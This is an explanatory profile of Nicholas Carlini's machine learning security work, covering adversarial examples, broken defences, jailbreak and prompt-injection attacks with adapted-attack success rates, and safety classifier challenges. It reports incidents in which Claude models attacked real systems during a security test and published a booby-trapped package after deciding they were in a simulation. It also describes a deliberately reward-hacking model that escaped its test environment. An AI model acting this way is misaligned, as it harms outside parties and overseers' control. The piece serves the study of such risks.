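# Nicholas Carlini on machine learning security and AI safety

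## What did a decade of attacking models teach Carlini, and why tell alignment researchers?

Nicholas Carlini is a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, the study of how people can attack, mislead or copy models, or make them leak data, and how to prevent this. Carlini finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, spent the next seven years at Google Brain and its successor Google DeepMind, and announced a move to the AI company Anthropic in *Career Update* (2025). Carlini describes most of the work as building attacks that demonstrate security and privacy risks. In July 2024, Carlini shared lessons from that work with researchers in the neighbouring field of alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking.

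### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini illustrated the idea with a photograph of a tabby cat. A leading image classifier labelled it correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

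*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for an image *x* as an image *x′* that is within a small distance of *x* but that the classifier gives a label other than the true label of *x*. Researchers often measure this distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

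Finding such an image takes no new machinery. Training a model means reducing its loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The gradient of the loss tells the developer, for every parameter θ in the model, which way to nudge it and how much difference the nudge will make. Training repeats one small step many times:

θ ← θ − η ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*

An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and steps uphill:

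*x* ← *x* + α ∇<sub>x</sub>*L*

(η and α are step sizes.) After each step, the attacker moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told the audience. This had surprised him because he came from computer security, where nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled program to list its bugs, and people have to find them one at a time.

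Carlini began the story with *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that set off the boom in this research, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025) dates the first work on attacks against machine learning to 2004. Researchers are interested in the worst case, meaning the most harmful behaviour that any allowed input can produce, which turned out to be terrible in models whose typical behaviour was excellent. As Carlini said, nobody involved thinks the cat example matters in itself.

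### The record of broken defences

Checking a defence should be just as mechanical as attacking a model, since one can run the attack and measure the accuracy that remains. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried this on nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be secure against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. (They excluded two papers with proofs and one that only considered attackers without full access.) Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but the defence had spoiled the gradient that an attacker would follow to find them. The researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

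A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker by rounding the input, which leaves no slope to follow, or by adding randomness, which changes the gradient each time it is computed. It can also run the image through such a long computation that the gradient becomes far too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these. Against rounding, they ran the defence as written but computed the gradient as if the rounding step were absent or smooth. Against randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One team had protected its classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image, and had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. That team's own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, while the averaged attack reduced it to zero.

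Two defences were as robust as their inventors had claimed. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which is a real improvement over zero but well short of a working classifier.

This paper was one of many. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner, Carlini's doctoral adviser, had already bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini agreed, with caveats, that Carlini's papers had probably broken more defences of image classifiers than all other papers put together. Carlini explained that this was because Carlini enjoys breaking defences and tends to do it before others do.

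Carlini showed the alignment audience a recent example, a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. The attack supplied with the defence raised accuracy to about 100% on the sample tested. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

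The talk doesn't name the defence, but the details match SABRE. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four breaks of it. The original code replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate, and undoing that cut accuracy to zero. The second version added a rounding step that the SABRE paper had not described, with a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini got past it by inserting one function call. The third version rounded the input in another way, and Carlini disabled that line during the attack. The fourth version removed the rounding, and the same minus-sign trick as in the talk brought its accuracy down to 4%.

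The paper prints replies from SABRE's developers. They wrote that a rise in accuracy under attack is no surprise, because their defence filters noise and filters harder when there is more of it. They had also understood an "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image. In the field, the term usually means an attack designed for one particular defence by someone who knows how it works, and the developers said they had left that for future work. This second reply concedes most of the dispute, because a real attacker will read about the defence and design such an attack.

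Carlini called the demonstration an anecdote with a sample of one. A later case is a better test because the defence was more careful and the attackers also made a mistake. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Carlini, tested a defence that scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a ready-made bundle of four attacks. An attack fitted to the defence reduced its score to 11%. But the first version of their report had a bug that allowed changes to the image ten times larger than the rules permit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but it is a little alarming that some of the field's most practised evaluators could get the measurement wrong on its best-understood problem.

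### Where the benchmark stands

Carlini expected people to object that one can always find weak papers to criticize, so he showed a chart of the best CIFAR-10 results over time, as measured by AutoAttack. In 2020, results had been improving steadily enough that one could project about 90% by 2024, but they then flattened.

Anyone can check this on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The adversarial training method from 2018 scores 44.0%, the best entry from October 2020 scores 65.9%, and the leader, from 2024, scores 73.7%. "Plateau" is a slightly strong word for a gain of nearly eight points, though the previous 22 points took less than three years. The leader has not changed since the talk. It was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, also ranks it first. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers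 Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* in 2025. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a model with 75.28% under AutoAttack as the most robust, but RobustBench ranks that model second because an attack adapted to it lowers its score to 73.1%.

Recent progress may have stalled partly because people have neglected the benchmark. All 98 models in Bunzel's copy of the CIFAR-10 table date from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that people have stopped submitting new ones. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 75.28% model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%.

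Carlini told the audience that any five-year-old could solve the problem that nine thousand papers had not. That somewhat overstates how well people do. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by the researchers behind the leading model, reports that people in a small study scored around 90% on attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. The fair comparison is therefore 74% for the model and 90% for people. That gap is still wide, and the researchers estimated that closing it by scale alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

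A defender might be content with a defense that works 74% of the time. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini explained why an attacker is content with it too. If a defense works 70% of the time, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed at least once. If the tries are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76%.

### The warning

Carlini gave the talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop on July 21, 2024, just before that year's ICML, a major machine learning conference. (The event's listing, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), dates the individual sessions July 20.) The workshop had 129 participants, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), a write-up by FAR.AI, the AI safety nonprofit behind the event. Carlini opened by saying he was among the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He presented the talk as a cautionary tale rather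 than advice, but went on to give some advice as well.

GPT-4 declines when asked how to end all humans, but it may answer if the question is reworded or followed by a string of characters that an attacker has computed. A prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Developers can therefore make a model look aligned on ordinary inputs fairly easily, but they want one that stays aligned on the worst input. Researchers working on image classifiers set themselves a similar goal ten years earlier.

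Carlini thinks alignment researchers face a harder problem than researchers who work on image classifiers. An image classifier only has to give an altered picture its original label, which is easy to specify. But nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model has explained how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even if someone could, an attacker using gradients would need a function that rises smoothly as the attack gets closer to succeeding. Attackers can instead try to raise the probability that the model's reply begins with something like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". This sometimes works, but when it fails, some other phrasing may still succeed. Text is also made of separate tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so an attacker cannot change a sentence by tiny amounts as they can a pixel. That leaves people trying prompts by hand. Carlini feared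 a repeat of the image defences, "but worse", with claims of robustness that nobody can confirm or refute.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini said it might be. An image classifier takes in perhaps a million continuous numbers, while a thousand-word prompt offers a choice of about a hundred thousand tokens at each position, which is a far smaller space. But it was harder to tell whether a defence for text worked. Carlini could judge an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone in the world could do that for a language model. He and three co-authors made the same case in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describing the new problems as less clearly defined and harder to solve.

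Carlini's practical advice to alignment researchers was to choose problems carefully. If an alignment problem contains the whole adversarial example problem plus something more, Carlini said, "you're going to lose". Carlini worries about malicious users, but also treats a determined adversary as a way to estimate how badly a model could behave by accident.

The history behind this advice includes two separate failures, which don't apply equally well to alignment. First, researchers published defences that a competent check would have shown to be broken. That was a failure of method, and it should get worse wherever checking is harder. Second, researchers checked adversarial training honestly for years, but its accuracy under attack still stalled at seventy-something percent. That is evidence about one demanding threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do), in which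 the attacker sees everything and may alter every pixel. Carlini conceded that this may have been too hard a problem to pick. The result is less informative about alignment goals that assume a weaker attacker.

### Can alignment researchers choose a different problem?

Carlini said there were lots of ways to avoid the adversarial example problem but did not name one. FAR.AI had already published a reason to doubt that avoiding the problem is so easy, in its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which came out sixteen months before the talk.

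The essay points out that most proposals for aligning a powerful model rely on other models to help train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the main model then trains to score well with it. Wherever the reward model gives a bad answer a high mark, training pushes the main model towards that answer. In effect, training searches for the reward model's adversarial examples, even though nobody intends an attack. Developers have already seen a mild form of this. Reward models give high marks to gibberish, and developers have to add a penalty to keep the main model from drifting into it.

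More capable helpers may not be harder to fool. FAR.AI's researchers tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. A later opponent still won 76% of the time when KataGo searched ten million positions, though about two thousand are enough for superhuman play. The essay concedes that results from Go may not generalise, but the researchers had expected such failures to be rare there, because a Go program is built to withstand an opponent.

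They guess that there is a 20% chance someone solves robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance someone solves it afterward, and a 35% chance nobody ever does. Their standard for "solved" is low, requiring only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

FAR.AI and Carlini are similarly pessimistic about robustness, but they disagree about how much freedom researchers have to avoid the problem. Carlini assumes that some version of the alignment problem without an attacker is worth solving. FAR.AI assumes that alignment will rely on helper models, that these helpers will stay breakable, and that ordinary training pressure is strong enough to find ways to break them. The last assumption is the most open to challenge, because a training process usually has less access to a helper than Carlini has to an image classifier, and people can correct a reward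 model during training if they notice the problem in time.

FAR.AI's essay rates the risk of exploitation as high where a helper supplies the training signal, and low to medium where the main model only imitates human examples or a helper only inspects the finished model. A helper that plays no part in training gives the main model little to practise against, which is roughly the kind of problem Carlini was asking for. Both lower-risk approaches have drawbacks, though. Imitation tops out at about human level. With inspection, a company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to throw it away after one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, and every retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any safer.

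## Why does Carlini want safety claims tested by an adversary, and does the argument hold?

Carlini argues for using an adversary to estimate how badly a model could behave by accident, because an adversary would find any failure that randomness could find. Suppose a developer fears that a model will one day happen upon a way to deceive its users. If someone tries hard to make the model do this and fails, Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, then "randomness alone is also not going to make it work".

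### What random testing misses

An invented example shows the appeal of this. Say a model fails badly in one of every 1,000,000 conversations, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations picked at random. The chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

so the developer will almost certainly record a perfect score. By the time users have held a billion conversations with the model, it will have failed about 1,000 times. For a 95% chance of catching one failure beforehand, the developer would need about three million random tests. An adversary doesn't have to wait for bad luck, and can go straight to the strange inputs where failures seem most likely.

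In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues used a harsher version, in which a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Their conclusion was also more careful than the one in the talk. They wrote that if a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is "strong evidence" that unforeseen randomness won't either.

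### "Did not succeed" and "cannot succeed"

The careful version is the right one. Whatever mix of inputs users send, the average harm cannot exceed the harm from the single worst input:

average harm in use ≤ harm from the worst allowed input

If a tester could show that the right-hand side is close to zero, the left-hand side would have to be as well. But an attacker only finds some bad inputs, and there may be worse ones:

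harm from the worst input found ≤ harm from the worst allowed input

Both left-hand sides are below the same maximum, but that doesn't determine how they compare. A failed attack is reassuring only if the attacker was good enough to come close to the maximum.

A weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran the best text attacks of the time against three language models. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a chosen piece of toxic text. The better attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had such training. The researchers then built cases in which they knew, from brute-force search, that a working input existed. The attacks failed to find it,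 which showed that the low score on Vicuna was due to weak attacks. When the same team attacked models that also accept images, where an attacker can follow gradients, they easily got harmful text out of them.

### Failures with no attacker

A tester also has to be able to reach the situations that come up in use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes failures with no attacker present. Anthropic had given versions of its Claude model a standard security exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into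 real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total.

Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a random batch of 10,000 runs would contain no such failure about two times in three. But four of the six failures came from one exercise, in which the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Someone who knew about the shared name could have predicted the failures far better than someone who knew only the average rate.

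An adversary might have found this problem, since someone who wanted a model to attack a real company might well start by telling it that the company was part of a simulation. Anthropic's prompt did much the same by accident, which supports Carlini's view that attacks and accidents can share a cause. However, a tester who could only type questions into a chat window would have missed the problem, because finding it required control over the network and the name of the target.

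A model may treat a test differently from real use. Carlini's argument does not address this difficulty, but the incidents also bear on it. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, noted in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real machines. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents.

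People usually worry about the opposite problem, where a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it. In both cases the model's behaviour depends on whether it treats the scenario as real or staged, so an adversarial tester also has to vary how real the scenario seems. Otherwise, passing the tests may only show that the model behaves well when a scenario looks staged.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the diagnosis, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic now applies adversarial testing to the test environment itself by asking outside evaluators to have the model try to break out of it, under close supervision, before the real evaluation begins.

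The same post illustrates the opposite error, reading too much into a successful attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. People who try hard enough can often produce a failure, which shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen otherwise. Estimating that frequency still takes ordinary sampling under realistic conditions, with all the limits of the one-in-a-million example.

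### Why language model defences are harder to judge

The test therefore depends on how good the attacker is, and nobody has an attack on language models as dependable as gradient descent is on images. Rando and colleagues, who retitled their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for its 2026 publication, describe problems at every stage of an evaluation. A jailbreak can be any text, whereas an attack on an image is limited in how much it can change the image. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That judge may count a useless answer as a successful attack because it isn't a refusal, and attackers can fool the judge too. A defence that filters text in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A defence can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so researchers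 have to measure usefulness as well. Companies update their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

Rando and colleagues also answer the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but think it mostly reflects better behaviour on average, since most models still produce harmful text under a determined attack.

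In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how 12 published defences held up against a determined attack. Some defences aimed to stop jailbreaks, and others aimed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. Researchers had mostly tested such defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead fitted their attacks to each defence. They used automated methods that propose a prompt, score the result and try again, and they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

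| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions keep the model to its task or its rules | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on attacks (3) | The model practises on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
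| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | One failed in every case; the other failed 76% of the time, or 95% once the attacker knew its design |

These percentages don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's own test procedure. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A defence counts as broken here even if defeating it takes a day on a cluster of expensive chips, which might put off a casual attacker. The results do show that the original near-zero figures were no guide to how the defences would hold up against someone who had studied them.

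People did even better than the programs. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%, though the human score is collective, so one success among hundreds of participants was enough for each case. For images, a simple program had beaten any human. Nasr and colleagues conclude that judging these defences has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for one target.

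A defence that is harder to judge may still be easier to build. Carlini conceded this at the alignment workshop. In a 2025 guest lecture at Harvard, he also said that defence may be easier because attackers of language models usually lack direct access to the gradients, though he still thought the problem was very hard. This account of the lecture comes from a write-up by Ege Cakar, a student on the course, who paraphrases most of Carlini's answers.

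### Is machine learning too unlike computer security?

Much of Carlini's advice depends on the comparison with computer security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) gives two reasons to doubt that comparison. First, a machine learning model does a statistical task, so some errors are normal, and a defender who sees odd behaviour can't easily tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate input. Second, models are so complex that people struggle to interpret what they do, which makes them hard to control. The paper replies that security engineers already deal with intermittent bugs and with programs too large to read easily.

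That reply works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Carlini himself described the difference at Harvard, according to Cakar. A person can spend a week on an ordinary security flaw and come to understand it. With a model, researchers often have an attack that works but can't explain why. Carlini's example was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data at 150 times the usual rate. The obvious patch was to detect that attack and cut off the output, but the memorised data is still in the model, and another attack might extract it.

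Cryptography offers a better reply, because cryptographers also rely on something they can't fully prove. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini pointed out that nobody has a general proof that AES, a standard encryption method, is secure. Researchers have proved that particular known attacks won't work, and the best people in the field have tried and failed to break it for some 25 years. So a long record of failed attacks can justify trust, if the attackers were skilled and persistent. Carlini doubted that machine learning could follow the same path, though, because a model has to be useful first, whereas a cipher only has to resist attack.

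### What standard of proof does Carlini want?

Cakar reproduces a table from Carlini's Harvard lecture that shows what counts as secure and as broken in each field. Its numbers are roughly how many attempts an attacker needs.

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>127</sup> |
| Systems security | 2<sup>32</sup> | 2<sup>20</sup> |
| Machine learning | 2<sup>1</sup> | 2<sup>0</sup> |

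Cryptographers distinguish between the two numbers in the cryptography row even though either number of steps would outlast the universe. Carlini had explained to Cognitive Revolution that attacks only get better, so cryptographers start looking for a replacement when someone makes an attack twice as fast, long before it becomes practical. The last row is a joke, but its serious point is that people in machine learning call a defence secure if an attack works half the time and broken only if the attack always works. The model in the invented example fails once in a million tries, which is about one in 2<sup>20</sup>. People in systems security would call it broken, while a machine learning researcher would probably be very pleased with it.

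Carlini's proposals all tie confidence in a claim to how hard people have tried to prove it wrong, though nobody expects a chatbot to meet the standard for a cipher. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked anyone who invents a defence to try as hard as possible, once it is finished, to show that it doesn't work. This is a lot to ask of someone whose publication depends on the defence working, so it helps to let other people try. Nasr and colleagues want developers to make defences easy for outsiders to attack, and companies to give their human testers full details of how a defence works. Even then, an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

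A guarantee built into the design avoids some of this uncertainty. The defence that made Carlini most optimistic at Harvard was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one training example. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one example. For every set *S* of models that training might produce,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

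When ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without one person's record, so no attack on the model can reveal much about that record. This holds even if nobody understands the model. But the guarantee covers only privacy, and Carlini said that it makes training slower and the model less useful. He also said that hospitals haven't leaked patient data through their models because they haven't released any, which is a cruder way to get the same protection.

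For models that take actions, the equivalent is to limit what they are permitted to do. In a design that Carlini presented at Harvard, the model that reads untrusted documents cannot act on them, and the model that can act never receives the documents. An injected instruction to send someone's bank details to a stranger then has no effect, even if it completely fools the model that reads it. Carlini gave Cognitive Revolution a simpler example, in which the program controlling a web-browsing model blocks the model from typing anything into a password field. He admitted that this fails on a website that builds its password box in an unusual way, and that such rules make the system less useful. Permission limits also fail if they are set up wrongly. In the July incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one such limit, a sealed network, which someone had misconfigured.

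No such guarantee exists for keeping a model from explaining something dangerous, and here Carlini accepts a weaker defense. Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate models that check the user's prompt and the model's answer. Developers write down what is allowed and forbidden, generate examples from those rules, and train the classifiers on them. Carlini says this helps because it is hard for a model to predict the next word and censor itself at the same time, much as people may think of a rude reply before deciding not to say it.

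Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. To win, they had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. The prototype did much better than the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but its attackers also had a much harder task. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. His objection is fair, because an attacker may need an answer to only one dangerous question.

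A public challenge followed from February 3 to 10, 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In Cakar's account of the lecture, a couple of thousand people took part and a few got past all the defenses, even on the most dangerous questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies for attacking the next version.

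Carlini called the classifiers "very much a patch", and said that the world essentially runs on patches. He would prefer a defence that works universally but doesn't know how to build one. Larger classifiers are more robust, but they have to run on every query, so the developer must decide how much to spend on safety. The difference between universal and partial jailbreaks has also mattered outside the contest. In June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026), but the US government had already acted against its models because of what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

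## What changed Carlini's mind about language models, and why the move to Anthropic?

For several years Carlini thought language models had no practical use. In the essay *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he reviewed his talks from roughly 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about where these models were heading. He had studied them as "toy research objects" that might help with a narrow task such as translation. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not change his view, and neither did PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2022 and that could explain jokes.

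In about 2021, it seemed obvious to Carlini that training a language model to predict the next token would never produce answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that such a model would not build any internal picture of the world, and so would never be more than a simple statistical predictor. His prediction about coherence was testable, and it turned out to be wrong.

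### A safety agenda from a sceptic

In September 2021 Carlini nevertheless co-authored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), a research agenda on the dangers of powerful models. The paper divided the work into four problems. Robustness meant withstanding attacks and rare events, and monitoring meant spotting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment meant building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". Systemic safety meant using machine learning to protect the setting in which models run, for instance against cyberattacks.

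On robustness, they asked researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes. Someone who writes malware, for example, doesn't care whether the file resembles a harmless one, as long as the detector misses it. They also suggested that systems built to withstand an adversary might cope better with rare accidents, a tentative version of the argument Carlini later made to alignment researchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of alignment with the fact that developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a model on a measurable stand-in. In one boat-racing game, a program got a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. They concluded that the stand-in has to be adversarially robust when it is itself a neural network, such as a reward model.

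FAR.AI reached the same conclusion two years later. It is hard to reconcile with Carlini's advice in Vienna in 2024 to avoid alignment problems that contain the adversarial example problem. If the 2021 paper is right, any method that trains a model against a learned judge contains that problem. The two positions are consistent only if Carlini was advising researchers to look for methods that don't use a learned judge, which is much more to ask of them than it seemed at the time.

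The paper has four authors and doesn't specify who contributed what, so it is a poor guide to what Carlini himself expected of language models. A later talk, *Computer security in the age of large language models* (2023), better explains how he could have seen the models of the time as toys and still wanted to prepare for their successors. On one of its last slides, Carlini recalled having thought, five years earlier, that the research was meant for "some distant future", and he added on the next slide that this was no longer the case.

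The paper took the models of 2021 more seriously than Carlini says he did. It noted that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being explicitly taught, and warned that models fine-tuned for hacking could sharply reduce the skill an attacker needs, though it called the severity of that risk speculative. Carlini's job at Anthropic now includes measuring how well models find software flaws.

### From toys to tools

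By the 2023 talk, Carlini was telling a computer security audience that many of their tasks only needed solutions that were 90% right, and that language models could often provide them. Breaking published defences against adversarial examples was his speciality, and GPT-4 could already write code that did it. He predicted that refusing to use language models would soon sound like preferring pencil and paper to computers.

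Carlini's evidence came mostly from his own use of the models. In an August 2024 post that Willison quotes, he reported spending at least a few hours a week with language models over the previous year, and estimated that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code. That estimate may be off, since people can easily misjudge their own speed. He had also built nearly 100 automated tests from tasks he had given to models, so that he could try each new model on the same work. The tests are better evidence than his impression of his speed, though they cover only one person's work.

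Carlini told the podcast Latent Space, in *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, that people might believe him when he said language models were useful because his day job was to show that they have lots of problems and probably shouldn't be used in many settings. He had never used Docker, a tool for running programs in isolation, until that January, when he used a model to learn only the one thing he needed to know. Some things that would have taken him hours took ten minutes.

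In the March 2025 essay, Carlini defends this use of models by arguing that things should never be judged by the cases where they do worst, which is a surprising rule from a security researcher. The rule makes sense for a user, who chooses when to rely on a model and can run the code to see if it works, but not for a defender, because the attacker chooses which cases the defender faces. So Carlini changed his mind about how useful models typically are, while keeping his old view of their worst case.

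The change made the old view more pressing. Carlini's main worry in the essay was that models would make things up so rarely that companies would put them in charge of important decisions, until a mistake caused some catastrophic failure. A useless model would never get that far. He took up the harms at length in November 2025, in *Are large language models worth it?*

### Two futures

In March 2025, Carlini would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if the models of 2030 were merely cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between but thought it a mistake to rule out either outcome. Nearly everyone he met disagreed with him. Alignment researchers in San Francisco considered him a naysayer, while ordinary programmers thought he was crazy.

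The case for rapid growth rests on technologies that help to improve themselves. Engineers needed chips made by one process to design the next, finer one. Carlini thought language models might work the same way. His example was r1, a Chinese model from DeepSeek. Its developers had an earlier model attempt hard problems, then trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. Carlini would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one.

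To illustrate how progress could plateau, Carlini used the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, so an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Spending on the largest language models had grown even faster, from tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. Investors could lose patience too, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had just proved only slightly better than GPT-4. Carlini, who was due to start work at Anthropic the following week, also speculated that the company might be holding back its largest model because it was "just not that impressive".

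Carlini still believed that something fundamental would stop exponential growth, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what. His only argument was that anything scaled up across many orders of magnitude tends to hit unforeseen problems. Physical laws explain why nobody can reach the moon with a taller tower or a hot air balloon, but nobody has found such a law for language models. People had instead named things that models supposedly couldn't do, and each time a model did one of them, they named another.

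Carlini asked sceptics to commit in advance to a limit that would change their minds if a model passed it. This is a fair test of a sceptic's reasoning, but it can't show that there is no limit. Even after ten predicted limits have proved wrong, there could still be a real one that nobody has guessed, which is more or less what Carlini himself believed.

### The limits in December 2026

Carlini offered four candidate limits and thought models had already partly crossed three of them. The fourth has since had a hard test: on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer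 check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Further computer checks confirmed both the original and a much shorter version posted on November 25 (Michael Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Proposed limit | Carlini's comment in March 2025 | What the Riemann proof adds |
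|---|---|---|
| Models can't learn from little data, such as a new board game from its rules | Partly wrong: OpenAI's o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four examples, at great expense | Little, because Claude had trained on vast amounts of text |
| Models can't do better than their training data | Partly wrong: models trained on weak players' chess games learned to play better than any of those games | Nobody had a proof to put in the training data |
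| Models can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Partly wrong: they can write out intermediate steps and build on them | The original proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the shorter version to 76,000 |
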